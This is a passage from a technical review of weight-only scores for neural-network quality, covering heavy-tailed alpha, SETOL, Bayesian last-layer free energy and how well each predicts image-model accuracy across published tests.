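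Hodgkinson and colleagues, two of whom made that argument, reply that it predicts the wrong kind of heavy tail. The proposed mechanism makes individual weights extreme, but in trained networks the eigenvalues are heavy-tailed and the weights are not. They add that the effect seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic. Their reply applies to the mechanism as researchers have analysed it so far. They say it is an open question whether a similar process could act directly on the spectrum.

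The heavy tails might also come from the data. Large datasets often have power-law spectra, which training could reproduce in the weights. A heavy tail might then reflect the training data more than how well the network learned from it. Hodgkinson and colleagues accept that the data play a significant part, but argue that they cannot be the whole explanation, because different architectures trained on the same data do not have similar power laws. Models trained on different data are still difficult to compare, since some of the difference in their alphas could come from the datasets.

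Their own proposal combines correlations in the data, less randomness late in training, and structure that the architecture imposes on the network's features. They describe the resulting spectra with a family of curves called the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur distribution. In an ordinary random matrix, eigenvalues repel each other and spread out fairly evenly. In the new family, a parameter κ sets the strength of this repulsion. A very large κ gives the Marchenko–Pastur law, while smaller values weaken the repulsion and make the spectrum more uneven.

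Researchers also dispute whether the tails are power laws. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) found that most singular values of trained networks behaved statistically like those of random matrices. Only the largest singular values and their singular vectors departed from this pattern, which fits the HTSR view that the learned information is in the upper part of the spectrum. But they also found that the large singular values did not in general follow a power law. Martin and Hinrichs suggest that findings of this kind come from the fitting method.

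The disagreement matters more for the theory than for the scores, because the arguments for treating an alpha of 2 as special depend on the spectrum actually following a power law.

### Layer quality in SETOL

SETOL is an attempt to provide the missing explanation of how the spectrum relates to accuracy. Martin and Hinrichs define a model's quality as its average accuracy on new data, and approximate it by multiplying together one contribution from each layer. To estimate a layer's contribution, they adapt an older model from the physics of learning, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". In SETOL, the trained weight matrix is the teacher, and the students are other matrices that might reproduce its outputs.

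The calculation averages over all possible students. It gives more weight to those that align with the teacher, and includes a term for how many students share the same correlations. For very large matrices, the teacher affects the result only through its spectrum. If the approximations hold, this explains how eigenvalues alone can carry information about accuracy. The squared quality of a layer is a sum over its largest eigenvalues,

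Q² = Σᵢ ∫ R(z) dz, integrated from the cut-off to λᵢ

where R, called the R-transform, is a function that summarises the spectrum. The analyst has to choose a form of R that suits the tail. Martin and Hinrichs can derive weighted alpha from this formula, but only in the special case of what they call ideal learning.

The formula needs a rule for which eigenvalues to keep, and SETOL uses one called the trace-log condition. The program rescales the spectrum so that its mean is 1, then keeps the largest eigenvalues down to the point where their logarithms add up to zero, or equivalently, their product is 1. The five eigenvalues from the earlier example (1, 1.5, 2, 4 and 10) have a mean of 3.7, so rescaling gives 0.27, 0.41, 0.54, 1.08 and 2.70.

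| Largest eigenvalues kept | Product after rescaling |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 |
| 2 | 2.92 |
| 3 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.17 |

The product passes 1 between the third and fourth eigenvalues, so the rule would keep three or four, while the power-law fit kept all five. According to Martin and Hinrichs, in an ideal layer alpha is 2 and the rule and the fit select the same eigenvalues.

The product measures how much the layer expands or shrinks volume in the directions it keeps. Requiring a product of 1 means that stretching in some of these directions balances shrinking in others. In SETOL, the condition arises when the calculation changes variables from the students' weights to their correlations. Martin later derived the same quantity directly from how the layer changes volume. Both derivations explain why the product matters, but the value of 1 is an assumption about good layers, which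 Martin justifies as a way of removing arbitrary differences in scale.

The theory makes several other assumptions:

- The quality of the whole network is roughly the product of separate layer qualities.
- A linear student–teacher model is a good enough description of a layer inside a nonlinear network.
- The matrices are large enough for results about infinite ones to apply.
- Two approximations from physics hold. The "annealed" approximation takes an average before a logarithm instead of after it, and the "high-temperature" approximation assumes that the training examples constrain the students only weakly.
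- Near the best state of learning, everything that helps the layer generalize lies in the directions kept by the trace-log condition.

SETOL is called semi-empirical because it takes the measured spectrum as an input. It does not predict a layer's spectrum from the data or the training algorithm, so it cannot explain why training should lead to an alpha of 2.

### Why alpha might be best at 2

In a 2026 paper, Martin argues for the value 2 using the renormalization group, a method physicists use to study how a system looks as they discard its finer details. Here the finer details are the small eigenvalues. Martin divides the rest into bands, each twice as wide as the one before, such as 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 8, and calls the sum of the eigenvalues in each band its energy. For a power law with exponent α, moving up one band multiplies the energy by 2^(2−α).

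| Alpha | Energy relative to the band below |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 |

At an alpha of 2, each band has half as many eigenvalues as the one below, but they are twice as large, so every band has the same energy. Above 2, each band has less energy than the one below, which Martin interprets as weak learning. Below 2, the largest eigenvalues dominate, which he interprets as overfitting.

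A second argument also puts the boundary at alpha = 2. If alpha is above 2, the average of a sample from a power law settles down as the sample grows. If alpha is 2 or less, a few extreme values dominate the average, and it can differ greatly between samples however large they are. Physicists call such an average non-self-averaging. Martin hypothesizes that a layer in this state reflects the accidents of its particular training sample, and so does badly on new data.

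The arithmetic in both arguments is correct, but the connection to learning is a conjecture. The arguments are also not fully independent, because both concern the mean of the same power law. A different quantity would give a different boundary. For the second moment, the mean of the squared eigenvalues, Martin calculates a boundary at an alpha of 3.

Martin chooses the mean because it is the first term in an expansion of SETOL's quality formula, and he drops the remaining terms. Those terms involve the second and higher moments, which grow much faster than the mean as the largest eigenvalue increases, so they may not be small enough to ignore when alpha is near 2. He acknowledges that scale-counting alone does not prove that training has a stable end point at alpha = 2, and he does not claim that any particular training algorithm converges to it.

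### What the tests found

Martin and Hinrichs tested SETOL's assumptions mainly on a small three-layer network, chosen because they could examine each step of the theory, and reported excellent agreement. When a layer's alpha fell below 2, they saw worse performance and signs of hysteresis, meaning that the layer's state depended on its earlier training. On large published models, they found that alpha and the trace-log condition usually agreed about which layers were close to ideal, but this agreement does not show that either measurement predicts accuracy.

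Martin reports a more detailed test from 2026 on 30 versions of a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. The versions differed in their random starting weights and learning rate, the size of the steps taken in training. Each version has two hidden layers, and fitting each layer separately gives 60 fits. The trace-log rule kept more eigenvalues than the power-law fit in all 57 cases where alpha was at least 2, and fewer in the other three. The difference shrank as alpha approached 2, as SETOL predicts.

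The agreement was imperfect. In five versions whose first layers had an average alpha of 2.004, the difference ranged from −10 to 13 eigenvalues. In SETOL's earlier tests, some layers with an alpha near 2 also had large gaps between the two cut-offs, and some layers of DenseNet, a family of image models, did not show the expected change of sign when alpha fell below 2.

The match also depends on how the analyst rescales the spectrum. The formula for alpha implies that the tail eigenvalues, divided by the cut-off, have an average logarithm of 1/(α − 1). When alpha is 2, the tail can therefore satisfy the trace-log condition only if it begins at about 37% of the value used for rescaling. Martin found almost exactly this in the five first layers when he divided by the mean eigenvalue. When he divided by the matrix size, 300, the average logarithm was −4.2 instead of 0. He offers a theoretical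 reason for scaling by matrix size, but says it is still an open question why the two rules' scales should line up.

The energy in the same five layers was not evenly spread either. When Martin split each layer's tail into four bands, the top band held 45% of the energy on average, whereas an exact power law with an alpha of 2 would put 25% in each. He suggests that sampling effects or departures from a perfect power law may be responsible.

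Martin's experiments with training algorithms are the most direct test of whether 2 is the best value. When a similar MNIST network was trained with AdamW, a widely used algorithm, the first layer's alpha quickly fell below 2 and stayed there, yet accuracy kept rising. After 20 passes through the data, its accuracy was comparable to that of a network trained with Muon, a newer algorithm, even though the Muon network's first layer still had an alpha near 4. Martin then added a correction to AdamW that pushed each layer's tail towards an exponent of 2. The correction moved the alphas as intended, but accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

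This network was accurate even with an alpha below 2, and correcting the alpha did not help. Most reasonable networks do well on MNIST, so there was little room for improvement. Martin also reports preliminary evidence that the same correction can restore accuracy in a badly overfitted network. That would support using alpha to detect severe overfitting, which is a weaker claim than saying that 2 is the ideal value for every layer.

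### A score derived from Bayesian model comparison

Wilson and colleagues start from the marginal likelihood, a standard measure for comparing statistical models. It is the probability a model gives to the observed data, averaged over all the parameter values the model might have had. A model scores badly if it fits the data poorly or is so flexible that it could have fitted many other datasets equally well. The free energy is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so lower is better.

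Calculating it normally requires the training data. The derivation removes the data by splitting the network at its last layer. Everything before that layer turns n training examples into a table of features, Φ, with one row per example. The last layer multiplies these features by its weights, W, to produce m outputs for each example. The correct outputs form another table, Y.

Wilson and colleagues assume that, before seeing the data, the last-layer weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero. They also allow for a small amount of noise in the outputs. Averaging over the weights gives a free energy with two main terms. Leaving out constants and scale factors, these are

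trace[Yᵀ K⁻¹ Y] and log det K

where K is ΦΦᵀ plus a small multiple of the identity matrix that represents the noise. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the determinant (det) is the product of its eigenvalues. The first term is large if the features are badly suited to producing the correct outputs. The second is large if the features are flexible enough to produce many different outputs.

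The next step assumes that the trained network interpolates, meaning that it reproduces every training output exactly, so ΦW = Y. It also assumes that training has found the smallest-norm weights that do this, W = Φ⁺Y, where Φ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Φ (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none). Finally, the derivation requires the features and outputs to have the same rank.

As the noise goes to zero, both terms simplify. Substituting the formula for W turns the first into the trace of WᵀW, which is the sum of the last layer's eigenvalues. The second becomes log det(YᵀY) − log det(WᵀW), plus a term that depends only on the noise and the size of the dataset. Two models trained on the same data have the same Y, so everything except the term in W cancels when an analyst compares them. What remains is the last-layer free energy,

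F = (c/2) × (mean of the eigenvalues) − (1/2) × (mean of their natural logarithms) + (1/2) ln(2π/c)

The constant c describes how strongly the initial assumption favours small weights. An analyst without data can set it to the value that minimises F, which is 1 divided by the mean eigenvalue. The formula then reduces to

F = 1.42 + (1/2) ln(arithmetic mean / geometric mean)

With this choice, F measures the shape of the spectrum, because multiplying all the weights by a constant changes both means by the same factor. For the eigenvalues 1, 1.5, 2, 4 and 10, the arithmetic mean is 3.70 and the geometric mean is 2.61, so F is 1.59. If all five eigenvalues were equal, F would be 1.42, its lowest possible value.

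This result fits poorly with HTSR. A heavier tail usually increases the ratio of the two means and so makes F worse, whereas WeightWatcher treats a heavier tail as better until alpha falls to 2. F and alpha also depend on different parts of the spectrum. Lowering the smallest of the five eigenvalues from 1 to 0.01 raises F from 1.59 to 2.03, but in a real layer an eigenvalue that small would be well below the cut-off and would not affect alpha. Evidence that F predicts accuracy therefore does not necessarily support alpha.

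F has also been applied to models that the derivation doesn't cover. The derivation assumes regression, in which the network predicts numbers, but most of the networks tested choose between categories. Large language models usually do not reproduce their training data exactly, so they violate the interpolation assumption. They also tend to have more outputs than features, which requires a second version of the formula that is strictly valid only for comparing models with the same number of features. F still correlates with accuracy in two families of language models and in many image models, though not in vision transformers or in networks that randomly switch off features before the last layer during training. The derivation cannot fully explain the correlation in models that violate its assumptions.

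### What "optimal heaviness" means

To connect F with heavy tails, Wilson and colleagues calculate it for spectra that follow the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Besides κ, this distribution has a parameter β, which controls how fast the density falls at large eigenvalues. They define heaviness as h = κ/β and prove that, for a fixed κ and a smallest eigenvalue near zero, F has a single minimum at

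h = 2γ/c

where γ is the shorter side of the matrix divided by the longer. This is the sense in which an optimal tail heaviness exists.

The heaviness h is a different quantity from alpha, because the density of the theorem's eigenvalue distribution eventually falls exponentially and so has no power-law exponent at its far end. The mean of the distribution is h/(2γ), and the optimal h is the value at which this mean equals 1/c. For a fixed κ, the theorem therefore gives the best overall size of the weights. Wilson and colleagues point out that one way of rescaling h puts the optimum at 2, which resembles the HTSR value, but another puts it at 1.

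Wilson and colleagues also prove that once h is optimal, increasing κ always lowers F. By their formulas, the variance at a fixed mean is proportional to 1 + 2/κ, so a higher κ makes the eigenvalues more even. In the limit of large κ, the spectrum becomes the Marchenko–Pastur law, which is also the spectrum of random weights. They explain that a network with random weights would not fit its training data, so trained networks generally cannot reach this limit. On their account, the best network is the one that fits its data while keeping its spectrum as close as possible to a random one.

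They then followed image networks through training and found that test error was lowest when h reached its optimal value. This match is not independent evidence, because they had set c using the weights from the point of lowest test error, which by their formula makes h optimal at that point. The free energy also followed the rest of the test-error curve closely, with correlations above 0.9. The choice of c does not guarantee this, but fixing the position of the minimum makes a high correlation easier to get. When they set c from the current weights at each step, as someone without test data would have to, the correlation became very poor. They list the need to tune c afterwards as a limitation.

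### Training on shuffled labels

Wilson and colleagues also randomly shuffled the training labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and trained ResNet18, an image network, on the result. The shuffled labels had no connection to the pictures, so a network trained on them could do no better on new pictures than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy. ResNet18 still memorised the training labels, eventually reaching 99% accuracy on them.

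Accuracy cannot distinguish versions of this network, so the experiment measured cross-entropy, a loss that penalises confident wrong answers. The best strategy is to give every category a probability of 10%, but a network that has memorised random labels tends to make confident predictions, which increases its loss.

The high-temperature distribution fitted the spectrum of a convolutional layer very well, even though there was nothing useful to learn. This weakens any argument that a heavy tail alone shows good learning. Memorising labels also requires coordinated changes to the weights, which can produce the same kind of spectrum as learning that generalises.

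The free energy of that layer still tracked the test loss during training, with a correlation of 0.82. The derivation applies only to the last layer, so this result has weaker theoretical support than a last-layer result would. The correlation suggests that the score responds to how badly a network has overfitted, even when nothing it learned is useful. But the correlation comes from versions of one network during a single training run, and the score's absolute value did not separate the trained versions from the untrained one. An auditor with only the finished file would have seen a spectrum that fit a heavy-tailed distribution well, and no sign that the labels were random.

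## How well do the scores predict the accuracy of image models?

On the public image models of 2020, weighted alpha usually ranked networks of the same architecture correctly by accuracy, but ordinary norms did nearly as well. When researchers repeated the comparison on newer models in 2026, weighted alpha's correlation with accuracy changed sign. A contest involving about 150 small networks helps explain why a score that works on one collection of models can fail on another.

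Tau can also be converted into the share of model pairs that a score puts in the right order. If there are no ties, and tau is positive when the score works as intended, that share is (1 + tau)/2. A tau of 0 therefore means 50%, the same as guessing.

### The 2021 test on public models

Martin and colleagues used models that others had trained and did not check the reported accuracies. Their main test used networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Accuracy here means top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the network's top-ranked label is correct.

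Three of the four model series, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, came with PyTorch, a widely used software library. The fourth, which the paper calls ResNet-1K, was a larger set of ResNets from a public repository. Models within a series share a basic design and differ mainly in the number of layers. The table gives Kendall's tau between each score and accuracy, where −1.0 is a perfect result.

| Series | Models | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha | Log alpha-norm |
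|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | −0.79 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | −0.79 | −0.79 | −0.89 | −0.88 |
| DenseNet | 4 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The count of six for VGG is probably a mistake. The paper's plot of the series labels eight models (four depths, each in two versions). Eight models make 28 pairs, and one pair in the wrong order gives a tau of −0.93. Six models make 15 pairs, and one wrong pair would give −0.87.

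ResNet-1K is the only group of models on which weighted alpha did clearly better than both norms. Weighted alpha misordered about nine of the 171 pairs formed by its 19 models, while each norm misordered about 18. That is a real improvement, but the norms still ordered almost 90% of the pairs correctly. Martin and colleagues considered the norms' success a finding in itself, since theorists had mostly used norms to bound a single network's error or control its training, and nobody had shown that norms could rank published models.

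Martin and colleagues also fitted straight lines to predict accuracy from each score. For ResNet-1K, the line based on weighted alpha had a typical error of 1.8 percentage points, against 2.4 for the Frobenius norm and 2.8 for the spectral norm. For VGG, the spectral norm had a smaller error than weighted alpha, at 0.23 points against 0.48. These errors are optimistic because they were measured on the same models used to fit the lines. An auditor would also need several models of known accuracy from the same series to fit a line.

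The norms' closeness to weighted alpha is not surprising. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, introduced weighted alpha and tested it on more than 50 ImageNet models from 15 architectures. One theory favored a small alpha and another favored a small norm, but a small alpha means a heavy tail, which often makes the norm larger. Martin and Mahoney proposed that alpha times the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue is roughly equal to the logarithm of the squared Frobenius norm. They derived this only for random square matrices with an alpha close to 1, and relied on simulations and trained networks to extend it to larger alphas. To the extent that the relation holds, weighted alpha measures a layer's size, as the norms do.

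### What four to six models can establish

A score unrelated to accuracy would put four models in exactly the right order one time in 24, and six models one time in 720. Chance could therefore explain the DenseNet result taken alone, but it is a poor explanation for all four series together, and it cannot plausibly explain a tau of −0.89 across 19 models.

Depth is a more serious problem. Martin and colleagues report that in the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet series, the shallowest model is the least accurate and the deepest is the most accurate. Any quantity that falls steadily as networks get deeper would rank these models well, even if it was unrelated to how much they had learned. An auditor could get much the same ranking by counting layers. The small series therefore show that the scores match an order most practitioners would have guessed, but not that the scores can identify a badly trained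 model among several of the same depth.

Such small series cannot show which score is best either. All four scores have a tau of −1.0 on ResNet and DenseNet, so those nine models cannot be used to rank the scores. The results are also fragile, since swapping two neighbouring models in a series of four changes tau from −1.0 to −0.67.

Sources disagree about whether the two ResNet series were trained on different data. Martin and colleagues write that the PyTorch models were trained on the full ImageNet and the ResNet-1K models on a much smaller version, ImageNet-1K. Wilson and colleagues describe the PyTorch models as trained on ImageNet-1K too. If Wilson and colleagues are right, comparing the two series does not test how training data affect the scores, and the weaker correlations for ResNet-1K probably reflect its greater variety of models.

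### The wider set of models

Martin and colleagues then considered more than 450 image models from the public repository. They give detailed results for 211 of them, in 27 families, where a family is one architecture trained on one dataset. The paper's summary table is unusable because it gives average taus of nearly 4, and tau cannot exceed 1. The table below instead averages the results for individual families, counting each family equally and reversing signs where necessary so that a positive tau means the score worked as intended.

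| Families | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K (13) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Four other datasets (14) | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| All (27) | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Weighted alpha clearly outperformed the Frobenius norm on ImageNet-1K but did clearly worse on the other datasets, so the two did equally well overall. Part of weighted alpha's deficit comes from two families trained on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs, where its taus were −0.33 and −0.20. Each norm had taus of 1.00 and 0.87 on the same families, respectively. Without those families, weighted alpha averages 0.71 and the Frobenius norm 0.63. Families range from four to 20 models, and a few unusual families can move the average.

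Results for single families vary even more. On ShuffleNet, an architecture designed for small devices, weighted alpha had a tau of 0.85 and the spectral norm 0.09. On a set of 12 VGG models, weighted alpha had a tau of 0.42 and the spectral norm 0.79. These models overlap in design with the VGG series on which both scores had reached 0.93, so the result depends on which versions of an architecture an analyst includes.

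The choice of families also favours the scores. Martin and colleagues write that they kept families whose scores were related to test error as expected, although their detailed tables contain exceptions. They removed two models as outliers after looking at the plots, and dropped one family in which the norms showed no trend. An auditor who picks a new family will probably get somewhat worse results than these averages.

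Alpha is also hard to compare between architectures. In the VGG models, it rises from about 2 in the first layers to about 5 in the later convolutional layers, then drops to between 2 and 2.5 in the last three layers. In the deepest ResNet, it stays close to 2 through most of the network. In DenseNet, it varies widely and reaches about 8. Martin and colleagues suggest that DenseNet has too many connections, which leaves many of its layers poorly optimised. This is a hypothesis, and the pattern might instead be normal for the architecture.

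### A compressed network with misleading norms

In the same study, Martin and colleagues examined ResNet20, a small network trained on the CIFAR-10 images, before and after compression with software from Intel. Compression reduced its accuracy slightly, from 91.45% to 91.02%. The original model had larger spectral norms on average, the opposite of what we would expect if smaller norms meant better models.

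Martin and colleagues call this "scale collapse", where a change to a model dramatically alters the size of the weights in a few layers but barely affects the others. Compression can shrink a layer's weights without improving what the layer does. A score based on size then improves even though the layer has been damaged. The average alpha, which ignores size, was lower for the original network, consistent with its higher accuracy.

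The example is weaker evidence for alpha than it appears. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the two versions differ by 43 correct answers, which could partly be chance. The results for individual layers are also mixed. Two layers of the original network had alphas well above 6, and neither did after compression. Martin and colleagues take this to mean that compression repaired two undertrained layers, even though the compressed network was less accurate. The case does show that norms can mislead when somebody has modified a model after training, as people often do before publishing a smaller version.

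### Varying depth and training settings separately

Separating the effects of depth and training requires networks that differ in only one of them. A contest on predicting generalization at NeurIPS 2020, a machine-learning conference, provided such networks, and Martin and Mahoney later analysed them. One set contained 96 VGG-like networks trained on CIFAR-10. The other contained 54 networks of a different design, trained on SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street.

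The organisers had divided the networks into groups, and every network in a group had the same depth. Within a group, the main differences were in three training settings:

- batch size, the number of examples the network sees before each update
- dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training
- weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero

The SVHN networks showed Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data. The six invented networks below illustrate how this can happen.

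| Depth | Accuracy | Alpha | Log spectral norm | Alpha × log norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 layers | 80% | 2.0 | 1.90 | 3.80 |
| 7 layers | 78% | 2.2 | 1.85 | 4.07 |
| 7 layers | 76% | 2.4 | 1.80 | 4.32 |
| 13 layers | 90% | 3.0 | 1.10 | 3.30 |
| 13 layers | 88% | 3.2 | 1.05 | 3.36 |
| 13 layers | 86% | 3.4 | 1.00 | 3.40 |

At each depth, a lower alpha goes with higher accuracy, as heavy-tailed self-regularization predicts. But every deeper network has both a higher alpha and higher accuracy than every shallower one. Of the 15 pairs of networks, alpha correctly ranks the six of equal depth and incorrectly ranks the nine of unequal depth. Someone who pooled all six networks would conclude that a higher alpha goes with higher accuracy.

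The norm has the opposite problem. It correctly orders all nine pairs of networks with different depths, because the deeper networks have smaller norms, but between networks of the same depth, the more accurate one has the larger norm. Multiplying the two scores, as weighted alpha does within each layer, ranks all six networks correctly.

The product doesn't always work, however. If the norms of the three shallow networks were 1.9, 1.7 and 1.5, the products would be 3.80, 3.74 and 3.60, and the least accurate network would look best. Weighted alpha works only when the factor that ranks the networks correctly varies enough to outweigh the other.

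Both situations occurred in the contest. The next table gives the average tau between each score and test accuracy within groups of equal depth, with the range across groups in brackets. The theories predict negative values.

| Score | CIFAR-10 (six groups) | SVHN (four groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Average alpha | −0.41 (−0.55 to −0.10) | −0.63 (−0.87 to −0.25) |
| Log spectral norm | 0.61 (0.41 to 0.73) | 0.36 (0.01 to 0.60) |
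| Log Frobenius norm | 0.07 (−0.30 to 0.58) | −0.57 (−0.87 to −0.05) |
| Weighted alpha | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.70) | −0.53 (−0.87 to −0.14) |
| Average KS distance | −0.22 (−0.82 to 0.18) | −0.66 (−0.87 to −0.25) |

Alpha's correlation with accuracy had the expected sign in all ten groups, which is the best evidence in this section that the shape of the spectrum is related to training. Alpha ordered about 70% of pairs correctly in the CIFAR-10 groups and just over 80% in the SVHN groups. The spectral norm's correlation had the wrong sign in all ten groups. For the CIFAR-10 networks, a larger norm was a better indicator of accuracy than a smaller alpha.

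When Martin and Mahoney pooled the SVHN networks, both trends reversed, and higher accuracy went with lower norms and higher alphas. They concluded that scale measures capture large changes to the architecture, such as depth, while shape measures capture the effect of training settings. Both datasets provide evidence for the claim about alpha, but the evidence for the claim about the norm comes only from the SVHN networks, which have three different depths. In the pooled CIFAR-10 networks, larger norms still went with higher accuracy.

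Martin and Mahoney also wrote that weighted alpha "corrects for" the paradox, and suggested that this explains its success on public models. That is a fair description of the results for the SVHN networks. But among the CIFAR-10 networks, weighted alpha was almost uncorrelated with accuracy in five groups and strongly correlated in the wrong direction in the sixth, so on average it did slightly worse than guessing.

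Martin and Mahoney suspected that many of the CIFAR-10 networks were overtrained, because in most of the groups, networks with higher training accuracy had lower test accuracy. If overtraining is why weighted alpha failed, the score is least reliable on models with a fault that an auditor would particularly want to find. An auditor with no training data also cannot check for this warning sign.

Martin and Mahoney proposed average alpha and the KS distance as quality scores after a preliminary look at these same networks, so the contest was not an independent test of either. Alpha's result is unlikely to be an accident of that choice, because the sign of its correlation is consistent across ten groups, but the size of the correlations may overstate how well the scores predict accuracy.

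### Larger tests of generalization measures

Two studies outside the WeightWatcher project tested many measures, including norms, on much larger collections of networks. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) varied seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the training algorithm. Three choices for each setting gave 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10. Repeated runs and a second dataset, SVHN, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

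The study tested how well each measure predicted the generalization gap, which is a network's error on test data minus its error on training data. A small gap doesn't imply high accuracy, because a network that does equally badly on both has no gap. In this study, though, the gap is roughly equal to the test error, because the networks were trained until almost all had more than 99% training accuracy.

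Their results for norms agree with the contest's results on training settings. A successful measure would have a positive tau, but one based on the product of the layers' spectral norms had an overall tau of −0.537, and its tau was negative for all seven settings. The sum of the squared weights did little better than guessing, with a tau of 0.073.

The worst failure was on depth, with a tau of −0.908, although Martin and Mahoney found that the spectral norm handled depth well in the SVHN networks. The difference between the two measures may explain the disagreement. A product of norms usually grows as layers are added, and WeightWatcher corrects for this by averaging.

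Jiang and colleagues also considered a hypothetical measure that ranks networks correctly by depth and orders networks of the same depth at random. Across their whole collection, it would have a tau of 0.362, which is better than most of the real measures they tested. When they compared only networks that differ in a single setting, and averaged over the seven settings, its result fell to 0.11. The 2021 study of public models did not include this control.

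The best measures in the study estimated how far one can disturb a network's weights before its training error rises. They need the training data, so someone who has only the weights cannot use them. Prediction is hard even with that data, since the highest overall tau was 0.484, or about 74% of pairs ranked correctly.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues against averaging because a theory of generalization should hold everywhere within its range, and an average can conceal conditions under which it always fails. The researchers compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting, such as having two layers or three, and recorded how often each measure predicted the direction of the change in error. They discarded comparisons whose difference in error was too small to distinguish from random variation between training runs. Changes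 in width affected error so little that only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons remained.

Across about 1.6 million evaluations of 24 measures, every measure had at least one comparison that it got wrong in every repetition. Most measures did well when the amount of training data changed, and norms did better than other measures when the learning rate changed. When depth changed, many measures were wrong in most cases.

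A score that is right for 90% of realistic choices can be useful to an auditor even if it always fails for some unusual ones. But an auditor who has only the weights doesn't know which training settings differ between two models, and so can't tell whether a comparison is one of the exceptions.

Neither study tested alpha, so neither contradicts the contest results for it. But the contest results are less impressive under the stricter standard than when averaged. In alpha's weakest group, a tau of −0.10 means that it ordered only 55% of pairs correctly.

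### Repeating the comparison in 2026

In 2026 Wilson and colleagues published a direct re-test of the scores from the 2021 study. They used that study's version of WeightWatcher, 0.2.7, to rule out differences in software. They measured Spearman's rho between the scores and top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the network's five best guesses. Michael Mahoney co-wrote both studies, so the re-test did not come from a rival group.

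They began with the original weights of the ResNet, VGG and DenseNet models. Weighted alpha still predicted accuracy well, with a rho of −1.00 for ResNet and DenseNet and −0.98 for VGG. When they pooled the three architectures, rho was −0.87, which is better than the 2021 paper's warning about comparing different designs might suggest. The norms again did about as well, at −0.88 for Frobenius and −0.89 for spectral. Average alpha had the wrong sign, at 0.54, as it had in the pooled SVHN networks.

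The last-layer free energy predicted accuracy poorly across the pooled models, with a rho of 0.48, which has the wrong sign. VGG caused this, with a correlation of 0.81, while ResNet and DenseNet had correlations of −0.90 and −0.80.

They then tested models from torchvision, PyTorch's collection of image models, using the most recent weights available in May 2026. They left out vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) and models with dropout just before the last layer. They set the constant c in the free energy from each model's own weights, so the calculation needed no test data.

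| Family | Weighted alpha | Last-layer free energy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 1.00 | −0.80 |
| DenseNet | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| RegNet | 0.33 | −0.92 |
| ResNeXt | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| ResNet | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| ShuffleNet | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Wide ResNet | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All models pooled | 0.53 | −0.71 |

Across all the models, weighted alpha's correlation was 0.53, which is the wrong sign, so someone who used it to choose between models would tend to pick the less accurate one. The Frobenius norm (0.54), the spectral norm (0.35) and average alpha (0.58) also had the wrong sign. Free energy had the right sign in six of the seven families and in the pooled set.

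Part of the reversal is another instance of Simpson's paradox. The correlation for weighted alpha is negative, as expected, in five of the seven families but positive when the families are pooled, so differences between architectures must account for much of the positive result. The set of architectures also changed. The pooled figure for the old weights covers three architectures, including VGG, while the figure for the new weights leaves out VGG and adds several newer designs. The change from −0.87 to 0.53 therefore overstates the effect of the new weights alone.

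ResNet gives a cleaner comparison because it appears in both tests. Its correlation for weighted alpha went from −1.00 with the old weights to −0.20 with the new ones, while its correlation for free energy went from −0.90 to −1.00. This is the most worrying result for weighted alpha, since ResNet was one of its clearest successes in 2021 and the architecture had not changed. However, the result is based on only about five models. Several of the other families are smaller. Torchvision has only two Wide ResNets, so a correlation of −1.00 for that family means only that the score ranked two models in the right order.

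Wilson and colleagues guess that this happens because developers have tuned the current weights closely for accuracy, which may have left them "over-regularized in some sense". Regularization is any technique, such as weight decay, that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Strong regularization could change the size and spectrum of the weights in ways unrelated to differences in quality. Wilson and colleagues did not test this idea, for example by training the same ResNet with and without the newer techniques. If they are right, a weight-only score can stop working when training methods change, so an auditor would need to recheck it on recent models of known accuracy before relying on it.

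### Dropout and vision transformers

The pooled correlation of −0.71 for free energy excludes the models on which it failed. Wilson and colleagues report those separately.

| Models | Weighted alpha | Spectral norm | Last-layer free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With dropout before the last layer | −0.45 | −0.66 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformers | 0.07 | −0.31 | 0.14 |

For the dropout models, free energy had no overall correlation with accuracy. Within individual architectures, the correlation had the wrong sign for VGG, EfficientNet and MNASNet and the right sign only for MobileNet. Weighted alpha and the norms did better for these models, and weighted alpha had a rho of −0.81 within EfficientNet. Wilson and colleagues suggest that dropout may stop complex correlations from forming in the last layer, or that it may undermine the split between features and final weights that the derivation depends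 on.

None of these scores predicted accuracy well across the vision transformers as a group. In the Swin family, free energy had a correlation of −0.83, while weighted alpha had a correlation of 0.89, which is in the wrong direction. In the ViT family, both correlations were weak, at 0.20 for free energy and −0.30 for weighted alpha. Wilson and colleagues conjecture that treating everything before the last layer as a set of features is too crude for these networks, but that would not explain why weighted alpha, which uses every layer, also failed.

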